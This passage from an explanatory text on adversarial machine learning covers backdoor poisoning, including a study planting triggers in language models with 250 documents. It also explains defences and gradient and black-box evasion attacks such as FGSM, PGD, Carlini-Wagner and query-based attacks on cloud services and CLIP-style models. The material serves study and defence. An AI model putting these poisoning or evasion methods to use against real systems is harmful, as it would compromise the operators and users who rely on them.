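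This makes poisoning look more practical for large models, because a bigger training set gives the attacker more places to insert text without requiring much more of it. However, the experiments don't demonstrate a complete attack on a released product. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours that researchers can measure right after the first stage of training, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted then survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. The largest model had 13 billion weights, so the figure of 250 may not hold for much larger ones. The figure also doesn't carry over directly to pictures of road signs, because nobody ran the same comparison on them.

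### Checking the data and the model

Measuring accuracy on trusted held-out examples catches most availability attacks, because they make the classifier worse for everyone, but it misses a well-made backdoor. Developers have several other checks, but Vassilev and colleagues report serious gaps in all of them.

Defenders can remove suspicious examples before training. Nelson and colleagues, who poisoned the spam filter, proposed leaving out any example that lowers the classifier's accuracy when added to the training data. This works against their own attack, but a backdoored picture may not lower accuracy on clean pictures. Other methods look for examples that the network represents differently from the rest of their class. For example, a stop sign labelled as a speed limit should stand out among real speed limit signs. These methods work better when the poison is a fairly large part of the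 data, so an attacker who needs only a few examples has an advantage. Two of these methods failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors.

Developers can also examine the trained network. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern that makes the network give the same answer for pictures of any class. If one small patch makes the network classify every sign as a speed limit, the patch is probably a trigger. But this kind of search generally assumes a fixed pattern in a fixed place, and newer backdoors use triggers that move, spread across the whole picture or differ from picture to picture. Another approach trains a second classifier to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, which requires first training thousands of networks as examples.

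A developer can get a guarantee against a limited number of poisoned examples by dividing the training set into separate parts, training one model on each, and letting the models vote. A poisoned example can then affect only one vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote "stop" and 30 vote "speed limit". At least 20 models would have to change their votes to produce even a tie, so 19 poisoned examples cannot change the answer. However, each model trains on only one hundredth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate, and the guarantee would not cover an attacker with hundreds of poisoned examples.

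Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. If every training picture of a stop sign with a yellow square has the label "speed limit", nobody can tell from the data alone whether an attacker planted the square or the authorities use it that way. Their detection method relies on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and a careful attacker can try to violate that assumption. A person who knows road signs would notice the wrong label at once, but people can't check billions of documents.

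Ordinary security measures therefore remain important. Developers can restrict who may change the training data, record where each example came from, and verify that files haven't changed since someone checked them. If someone discovers a backdoor after release, these records also help developers trace the poisoned examples. These measures don't protect a customer whose supplier is the attacker, who has to choose a trustworthy supplier or train the network without one.

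### Whether real attackers compute small changes

Most research on evasion concerns small changes that an attacker computes from the classifier's gradient. Gilmer and colleagues found the security arguments for this work weak. More than fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker starts from a randomly chosen picture and can change it only within a budget ε, but Gilmer and colleagues found no real system whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable.

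The best-known example is a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, whereas a subtle computed alteration takes expertise and may fail in changing light or from another angle. Signs also fall over in storms, so a self-driving car already needs some way to cope with a missing one. The other standard examples have similar problems. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets gains little from a number plate that only software misreads, because a person may review the photograph, and covering the plate with mud would make it unreadable to both.

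The budget is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes many pixel values and can exceed any reasonable budget.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, supports the same point with evidence from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. According to a summary by Vassilev and colleagues, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had computed anything from the model.

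This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that computed attacks are absent, because the sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A successful computed attack could make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, which would have kept that page out of the sample.

Other cases also point towards simple methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are still impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can't see the weights, the systems don't answer their queries, and the measurements constrain one another. Even where attackers can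 query a system, published results may overstate how well attacks work. Recent studies reported that black-box attacks on image classifiers succeed more than 95 percent of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found them less effective against real cloud services.

The small-change rule can be justified even if criminals don't work this way. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate defences. Keeping changes small also makes the test easy to score, because a tiny change leaves the correct label the same, so a computer can check thousands of altered pictures without human help. With larger changes, someone would have to decide whether a heavily altered stop sign is still a stop sign. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced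 this measure as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder ones.

So far, robustness within a budget has carried over badly to other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence known in 2018 for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its budget. They changed only the background around each digit, by any amount. People could still read the digits, but the network got none of them right. In a second attack, they drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle. Without access to the weights, they typically needed six attempts to find a line that caused an error.

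Goodfellow, who was one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with part of its argument. The paper suggests that a defence which increases ordinary test errors should count as making the system less secure. Goodfellow replied that this depends on how often attackers turn up and how easily they can find and reuse an error. Suppose a defence costs a points of clean accuracy and gains b points under attack, and all errors are equally harmful. It is then worthwhile if the share of inputs that come from attackers is greater than

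a / (a + b)

The threshold was 7.1 percent for one defence he had helped evaluate. That calculation holds only for the attack tested. A spam filter's designer would also weigh the two kinds of error differently, because losing an important message is worse than receiving an advertisement.

The difference between computing a change and finding one by trial may also be smaller than the dispute suggests. The gradient mainly indicates which changes to try, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who runs almost the same search without it, by trying random changes and keeping whichever helps most.

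Tests with small changes are therefore more informative when a classifier fails them than when it passes. An attacker who can make any change that leaves a stop sign recognisable can make tiny changes too, so a classifier that fails on tiny changes also fails against this attacker. A classifier that passes may still fail on larger changes, as the experiment with the digits showed. For malware, even a failure may mean little, because the small change that fools the detector may not correspond to any program that runs.

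## Finding a small change that flips the answer

Training uses calculus to adjust a classifier's weights so that the loss falls on a fixed set of pictures. An attacker who has a copy of the trained classifier can use the same calculus to find a damaging change to one picture, adjusting the picture so that the loss rises while the weights stay fixed.

The two-input classifier from the section on training shows how similar the attacker's calculation is to the one used in training. After one training step, its weights were 0.4 for red and 0.1 for blue, and it gave a stop sign a confidence p of 0.70. In training, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight is (p − y) times the input, while in the attack, the rate for each input is (p − y) times the weight. The label y is 1, so the rates are −0.12 for red and −0.03 for blue, and removing red raises the loss faster than removing blue. For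 a deep network, developers compute gradients with *backpropagation*, which works backwards from the loss through the layers, and the attacker continues one step further, to the pixels.

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer, such as "speed limit sign" for a picture of a stop sign. The attacker then computes the loss with that class as the label and changes the picture to reduce the loss.

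### Measuring the change

Researchers usually scale pixel values to the range 0 to 1, so neighbouring grey levels differ by 1/255. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three most common measures of the difference between two pictures: ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0. Some attacks use a fourth, ℓ1. The table applies all four to a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers.

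| Measure | Definition | Every value moved by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any value | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the sizes of all changes | 96.4 | 3 |
| ℓ0 | Number of pixels that differ | 1,024 | 1 |

The two changes have almost equal ℓ2 values, although one is a faint pattern over the whole picture and the other is a white dot. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows the pattern but not the dot, while an ℓ0 budget of one pixel allows only the dot.

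Most published results use ℓ∞, commonly with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Budgets for handwritten digits are much larger, around 0.25 or 0.3. Each pixel of a digit is essentially either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digit after every pixel has changed in brightness by a quarter of the range.

### The fast gradient sign method

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture x, and δ the list of changes. For small changes the loss is roughly linear:

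L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best change is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the sizes of all the gᵢ. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the *fast gradient sign method*. It needs only one gradient computation. A value with a tiny gradient still moves by the full ε, because moving it uses up none of the budget for the others. Under an ℓ2 budget the values do share the budget, so the best change is proportional to the gradient itself, δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂.

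For a linear classifier, the score is exactly linear in the picture, so no other change within the budget does more damage. Suppose a stop-sign classifier receives 3,072 numbers, and every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. For one picture the score is 2, which corresponds to a confidence of 88 percent in "stop". An attacker with a budget of 8/255 lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.00157, and 3,072 of them lower it by 4.82. The score falls to −2.82 and the confidence to 6 percent. (This ignores the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.)

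If the attacker instead tosses a coin for each sign, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The net effect is typically 0.00157 × √3,072, or 0.09. The crafted change has an effect √3,072 (about 55) times larger, although both move every input by the same amount. To flip the answer, random signs would need an effect 23 times the typical size, which practically never happens. The crafted change is more than twice as large as it needs to be, because the score reaches zero when each input has moved by 3.3 grey levels.

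Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the method on a linear classifier that separates threes from sevens. The classifier got 1.6 percent of the clean digits wrong and 99 percent of the altered ones. The table shows their results for classifiers with ten classes. A maxout network is a neural network whose neurons each output the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier and pictures | ε | Error on altered pictures (%) | Average confidence (%) |
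|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, digits | 0.25 | 99.9 | 79.3 |
| Maxout network, digits | 0.25 | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15 | 96.6 |

Maxout networks of this kind misclassify only about 1 percent of unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 budget after rescaling the pixel values, so it isn't directly comparable with 8/255. For ImageNet, they show a single picture, where changing each pixel value by about one grey level was enough to change GoogLeNet's answer.

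### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient at the original picture, but in a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so a step in the best initial direction can overshoot. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an ImageNet experiment in which the classifier's error rate under this method stayed between about 63 and 69 percent as the allowed change grew from 2 to 32 grey levels. A larger allowed change gives the attacker far more pictures to choose from, so a good search should have done much better at the upper end.

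*Projected gradient descent* takes many small steps and measures the gradient again before each one:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random picture within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current picture.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, reset it to the nearest permitted value, and keep it between 0 and 1. This is the *projection*.
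5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising or the computing time runs out.

In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where Π is the projection and ∇L(xₜ) is the gradient with respect to the picture. The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence "descent".

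If a pixel's original grey level is 100 and the budget is 8 levels, it may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. With a step of 2, if the pixel starts at 103 and its gradient is positive for three rounds, it reaches 109, and the projection puts it back to 108. If changes to other pixels then turn its gradient negative, the next step takes it to 106. The fast gradient sign method would have moved it to 108 and left it there.

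Nothing guarantees that the search finds the most damaging picture within the budget, because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. The runs ended at points roughly as far apart as random ones, but with very similar losses and no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no other attack that relies only on gradients would find much higher peaks. They concede that isolated higher peaks could exist. (Developers also run this attack during training to make classifiers more robust.)

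*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used an earlier version of the method against malware detectors that count about 100 structural keywords in a PDF file. Deleting an object from a malicious PDF can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only increase the counts. The budget was the number of keywords added, an ℓ1 measure.

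The experiments used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half for training and half for testing, and each detector was set to raise a false alarm on 0.5 percent of harmless files. With 5 to 10 added keywords, malicious files almost always got past a linear detector. Its gradient is the same for every file, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually "/Linearized", which occurs mainly in legitimate PDFs. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a later review, these experiments were the first to show that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable too.

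Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because the search was weak. Their output was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the keyword counts towards those of known harmless files. This gave the search a direction to follow, and many more malicious files got past the networks.

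The same term changes what the altered inputs look like. Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten three until a linear classifier classified it as a seven. The result hardly resembled a seven without the term, but looked like a mixture of both digits when they included it. Including the term also made the score fall more slowly.

### The smallest sufficient change

A *minimum-change attack* looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, whereas projected gradient descent looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. A developer who knew the size of this smallest change for every test picture could calculate robust accuracy at any budget by finding the share of pictures that the classifier gets right and that need a change larger than the budget.

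The smallest ℓ2 change that flips a linear classifier's answer is the score divided by the ℓ2 length of the weight list. For the classifier with 3,072 inputs, this is 2/2.77, or 0.72. *DeepFool* (2015) extends this calculation to deep networks. The attack treats the network as linear around the current picture, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the answer changes.

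Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already searched for minimum changes when they reported adversarial examples for deep networks. They chose a target class and minimised

c · ‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, target class)

while keeping every pixel value valid. The constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts against the loss. They tried different values of c and solved each version with L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that uses gradients.

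The search found a small change that flipped the answer for every picture tried, in every network. For AlexNet, the ImageNet network, the root-mean-square average of the changes, which gives large changes more weight, was 0.0065 per value over 64 pictures, or 1.7 grey levels. AlexNet classified all the altered pictures shown in the paper as ostriches, including ones it had classified correctly before. For a small digit network with a test error of 1.64 percent, an average change of 0.058 was enough to make it misclassify every training picture. Random noise about seventeen times as strong made digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51 percent of them correctly.

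Carlini and Wagner kept the general form but replaced the loss. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(highest other score − target score, 0)

The second term becomes zero once the target class has the highest score, and from then on only the size of the change matters. If c is too small, the search barely changes the picture and the answer stays the same, while too large a c makes the search move too far at the start. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, narrowing the range over 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each.

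Using scores instead of confidences matters because the softmax is nearly flat when a network is very sure of its answer. In one comparison, the gradient of a loss based on confidence was about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean picture and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later on. Across the seven loss formulas that Carlini and Wagner compared, the size of the resulting changes varied by about a factor of three, and cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, was among the poor ones.

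They also avoid a separate step for keeping pixels valid by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w. They then round to whole grey levels and, if rounding breaks the attack, adjust individual pixels until it works again. Earlier attacks mostly ignored rounding, which made little difference for changes of 0.1 but matters for a change of one or two grey levels.

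The table compares the ℓ∞ version of their attack with the fast gradient sign method and an iterated form of that method, which is close to projected gradient descent. Each attack had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class. An attack counted as successful regardless of how large a change it needed, and the number in brackets is the average ℓ∞ change over the successful attacks.

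| Pictures | One gradient sign step | Iterated gradient sign | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 42% (0.26) | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.16) |
| CIFAR-10 | 51% (0.029) | 100% (0.014) | 100% (0.013) |
| ImageNet | 2% (0.064) | 99% (0.010) | 100% (0.006) |

Most of the improvement comes from taking many steps. Carlini and Wagner's refinements reduce the change a little further, but take about ten times as much computing time as the iterated method. Their advantage is larger under ℓ2, where their attack needed an average change of 0.32 to get any wrong answer on ImageNet, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. No attack took more than a few minutes per picture, so the computing time would hardly deter anyone. The single-step attack worked on every ImageNet picture when any wrong answer would do, so its 2 percent success rate reflects how hard it is to reach one particular class among 1,000.

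An ℓ0 attack can't use the gradient of the number of altered pixels, because that number changes only in whole steps. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes a method that starts with no altered pixels and adds the most influential ones, based on how each pixel affects the scores. The method altered about 4 percent of each image's pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner instead start by allowing every pixel to change. They run their ℓ2 attack, freeze the least influential pixel at its original value, and repeat until the attack fails. On ImageNet they had to change an average of 48 of 89,401 pixels to get any wrong answer, 410 to get a randomly chosen one, and 5,200 to get the most difficult class they tried.

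### Transfer from another model

All of these methods need the gradient, which an outsider can't compute without the weights. The outsider can instead attack a different model and hope for *transfer*, meaning that the altered picture also fools the target.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. They divided 60,000 digits into two halves and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second. They then altered test digits to fool one of the networks trained on the first half, and showed the altered digits to the other two networks. The table gives error rates in percent.

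| Test digits | Attacked network | Different size, same half | Same size, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient change (0.062) | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The smallest sufficient change transferred poorly to the network trained on other digits. This makes sense because a minimum-change attack stops as soon as the picture crosses the first network's boundary, and another network's boundary lies slightly elsewhere. Enlarging the change by about 60 percent raised the second network's error from 5.9 to 43 percent, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. Carlini and Wagner's attack can build in such a margin by requiring the target class to outscore every other class by a chosen amount. They recommend these high-confidence examples for testing whether attacks transfer.

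Different models also tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a maxout network, then gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time. Combining models gave little protection. A combination of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1 percent of images altered to fool all twelve together, and 87.9 percent of those altered to fool just one of them.

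An attacker who can submit inputs to the target can use its answers as labels to train a *substitute* model. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files, labelled by the detector under attack, and evaded that detector almost as often as with full knowledge of its weights. However, their files came from the same collection as the target's training data, and a real attacker might not have access to that collection.

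*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) removes that advantage by generating artificial inputs and using the target to label them. Adversarial examples made on a substitute trained on those labels fooled a network hosted by MetaMind 84.24 percent of the time, a model hosted by Amazon 96.19 percent of the time, and one hosted by Google 88.94 percent of the time. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that 800 queries were enough for the Amazon and Google attacks. Amazon's model was logistic regression, so the attack doesn't depend on the target being a deep network. Hiding only the target's gradients doesn't stop the attack, since the attacker uses the substitute's gradients.

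These were real commercial services, but the researchers had created the models on them with their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes such services, which customers train with their own data, from Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. The paper's attack targets Cloud Vision and uses no knowledge of its architecture or training data.

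### Estimating the gradient from answers

An attacker can also estimate the target's gradient from its answers, without a substitute. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can raise one pixel value slightly, submit the picture, and see how much the confidence changes. Doing this for every value takes 3,072 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 268,203 for the larger pictures that Carlini and Wagner used. For the linear classifier above, 3,072 queries would reveal the sign of every weight, which is all the attacker needs to find the most damaging change.

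Random patterns reduce the number of queries. The attacker adds a faint random pattern to the picture and submits the result, then subtracts the same pattern from the original picture and submits that. If the classifier is less confident in the correct class for the first version than for the second, the pattern points roughly in a useful direction. Averaging many patterns, each weighted by the difference in confidence it made, gives a noisy estimate of the gradient that is often good enough for projected gradient descent.

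An attacker learns less from each query when a service returns only a class name. The attacker can still start with a picture that already gets the desired wrong answer, such as a real speed limit sign, and change it step by step to look more like the stop sign, keeping only changes that leave the answer as "speed limit". This usually takes more queries than an attack that uses confidence scores.

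### Newer classifiers and vision-language models

These attacks still succeed against standard classifiers with current architectures. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran three ℓ1 attacks on six models. For ImageNet, the attacker had a total budget of 20, or 5,100 grey-level steps, to spread over the picture in any way. Biggio and colleagues allowed about the same total for a digit of 784 pixels. ResNet-50 misclassified 86 to 90 percent of the pictures it had previously got right, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, misclassified 64 to 76 percent.

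An ℓ1 attack tends to change a few values by a large amount. Shirian and colleagues tested whether the attacks needed such large changes by also capping the change to any single value. In each of the 18 combinations of attack and model, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95 percent of the original success rate. The largest change to any value typically fell by 80 percent, and the attack spread over nearly three times as many values. A filter that looks for a few conspicuous pixels would therefore miss many possible attacks. Results varied more for models trained to resist attacks.

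The limit has to apply during the search. When Shirian and colleagues ran the attack without it and trimmed the change afterwards, success was up to 88 percentage points lower. With the strictest workable limit, one established attack on ViT-B/16 succeeded on 67 percent of pictures, compared with 64 percent without any limit. A stricter limit can only remove options, so the unrestricted search must have missed some changes that would have worked.

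None of the six models is a vision-language model, so these percentages don't measure how often such models fail. The same method can still be used against them. CLIP scores each class by comparing the picture's list of numbers with the list for the class name. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels, as for a classifier with a fixed set of outputs. A model that writes its answer as text assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the attacker can lower the probability of the correct class name.

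A targeted attack is somewhat harder when the user supplies the class names, because the attacker may not know them in advance. But an untargeted attack doesn't need the names. The attacker can push the altered picture's list of numbers as far as possible from the original's, so that it probably no longer matches the right name, whatever the other names are. If the model's weights are secret, the attacker could make the change on a public model such as CLIP and rely on transfer, or estimate the gradient from the secret model's answers.

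## Why small changes are enough

An attacker can find a small change that flips a classifier's answer without knowing why the change works. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2013, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that there is still no consensus. The explanations suggest different remedies. Developers should collect more pictures if classifiers are fragile because they trained on too few, but more pictures may not help if the fragility follows from the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

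### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes are enough because deep networks are nearly linear. A deep network consists mostly of multiplication and addition, so when pixel values change slightly, its scores change almost in proportion. If an attacker shifts every value slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error, thousands of small effects add up, as in the earlier example with 3,072 inputs. The success of the fast gradient sign method supports this explanation, because its single step would achieve little if the gradient changed direction immediately.

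Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the formal argument unconvincing. They showed that a linear classifier is not fragile on some sets of classes. Suppose every pixel value is 0.7 in a light picture and 0.3 in a dark one, and the classifier compares the average with 0.5. An attacker must move the average by 0.2, or 51 grey levels, to flip the answer, whether the picture has 3,072 values or 150,528. The attacker's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score the attacker has to overcome. Tanay and Griffin also noticed that the altered threes and sevens that fool a linear classifier look very different from the altered photographs that fool GoogLeNet.

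The linear account also has trouble explaining attacks with many steps. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, these attacks reached a chosen wrong class far more often than single-step attacks did. If a network were linear across all the changes an attacker is allowed to make, a single step would work as well as many.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the decision boundary is tilted. They treat the data as lying on a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary can cross the sheet in the right place but at such a shallow angle that it stays close to the sheet on both sides. Suppose a classifier uses two measures of a sign. The first, its shape, is 1 for stop signs and −1 for speed-limit signs. The second, its grain, ranges only from −0.01 to 0.01. If the weights are 1 for shape and 10 for grain, stop signs score between 0.9 and 1.1, and the classifier gets every sign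 right. But a change of length 0.1, mostly to the grain, is enough to reach the boundary. If the classifier ignored the grain, the attacker would need a change of length 1.

Grain hardly varies in the data, so a large weight on it adds almost nothing to the training loss. Tanay and Griffin found that a strong penalty on large weights minimises the problem, and that the boundary overfits the training data by tilting when the penalty is very weak. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that *adversarial training*, which uses new adversarial examples generated throughout training, removes this tilt. Adversarial examples for networks trained this way lay closer to the sheet of natural pictures, and closer still when the attack used in training was stronger.

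Leaving the sheet can't be the whole explanation, though. According to Salvatore and colleagues, Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on it.

### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a classifier can rely on fragile directions without overfitting, because those directions help it classify new pictures too. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if

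E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the source of the pictures. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature is useful but *non-robust* if it helps predict the class but a small change by an attacker can make it indicate the wrong one. Suppose shape averages 1 for stop signs and −1 for speed limits, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, while grain averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a spread of 0.05. If both follow bell curves, shape alone classifies 84 percent of signs correctly and grain alone 98 percent. An attacker who can change either measure by 0.3 can lower the average shape of a stop sign to 0.7, which still indicates the right class, but can lower its average grain to −0.2, which indicates the wrong one. If the two measures vary independently,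 the classifier that is most accurate on unaltered signs gives grain 40 times the weight of shape, which tilts its boundary.

To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could teach the right classes:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class.
3. They altered the picture within a small budget until the classifier's answer was the target class.
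4. They replaced the picture's label with the target class. To a person, the picture still shows a dog, for example, but its label is "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and labels, then tested it on the original test pictures with their correct labels.

One version used a random target for each picture. In the other, all pictures of one class got the same wrong target, so every dog picture might get the target "cat". The table shows the percent accuracy on unaltered test pictures. The second collection is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

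| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered and relabelled, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered and relabelled, fixed target for each class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The last row is more surprising, because a classifier that had learned to recognize the visible objects from that training set would label an unaltered picture of a dog as a cat. The new classifiers must have learned something from the alterations that also helps on unaltered pictures.

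In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse. They took a network that had undergone adversarial training and used the features in its second-to-last layer, which the final layer turns into scores, to rebuild every training picture. For each one, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until its features in that layer were close to those of the original. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures had good accuracy both on clean test pictures and under attack. When they rebuilt the pictures from an ordinary network's features, the resulting classifier was accurate on clean pictures but had almost no robustness. The training procedure was the same both times, so the difference in robustness came from the pictures.

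The features account also explains why attacks transfer. Networks trained on similar data tend to find the same fragile features, so a change that exploits one of these features works on several networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures with fixed targets, which had been altered to fool a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these pictures, the more often attacks on ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that architecture.

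One objection to the relabelling experiment is that an alteration towards "cat" might contain faint traces of real cat features, which people could recognise if they were stronger. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 points of the 88 percent accuracy when the targets are random. The version with fixed targets is harder to explain this way, because a faint trace of a cat would have to outweigh a clearly visible dog that the label consistently contradicts.

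The other objection is a counterexample from Nakkiran (2019), *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, which constructed adversarial examples that exploit flaws in one particular classifier rather than properties of the data. They do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify clean pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and say their own findings don't rule out other causes. Both kinds of adversarial example therefore exist, but neither experiment shows how common each is among those that an ordinary attack finds.

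### Too few examples

A classifier may also need more examples to be robust than to be accurate. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for simple data in which each class follows a bell curve in d dimensions. As Salvatore and colleagues summarize the result, the number of examples needed for robustness grows at least in proportion to √d. By that rule, pictures with 150,528 values would need about seven times as many examples as pictures with 3,072.

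With data of this kind, the extra examples are needed to resist attacks. Suppose each of 3,072 inputs averages 1 for stop signs and −1 for speed limits, with independent random noise of about 3.7 added. A classifier that used a single labelled stop sign as its list of weights would classify more than 99.9 percent of new signs correctly, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the new sign, and the two mostly cancel when multiplied and added up. An attacker who may move each input by 0.5 can choose the direction of each change according to whether its weight is positive or negative. The errors in the weights then add up instead of cancelling, and the classifier gets about 98 percent of the signs wrong. If the weights are the average of ten labelled examples, their errors are much smaller, and the same attack almost never succeeds.

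Adversarial training works better with extra, artificially generated pictures, which Salvatore and colleagues see as practical support for this account. But more data has not made ordinary training robust. CLIP was trained on a huge collection from the web and is still easy to fool. The rebuilt training set of Ilyas and colleagues is also evidence against a simple shortage. It had one picture for each original, yet ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier, though a robust network had already selected what those pictures contained, so they carried information that the originals did not. A shortage of examples is probably a better explanation for why robustness is hard to learn than for why ordinary classifiers are so fragile.

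### Geometry in thousands of dimensions

Some researchers argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable in spaces with very many dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues count Shafahi and colleagues among them, whose paper has the title *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*

If a classifier divides the space of possible CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes of equal volume, almost every point in that space is close to every class. The space is a cube with 3,072 dimensions, in which two random points are typically 22.6 apart. Whatever the shape of a class, at least 88 percent of all points in the cube are within an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it. At least 99.8 percent are within 1.74, which is the distance a picture moves when every value changes by 8/255.

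However, almost every point in the cube looks like random noise. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the volume, and this calculation doesn't rule out a boundary that lies far from them. The argument shows that adversarial examples are unavoidable only for pictures spread widely enough through the cube, and photographs may not be.

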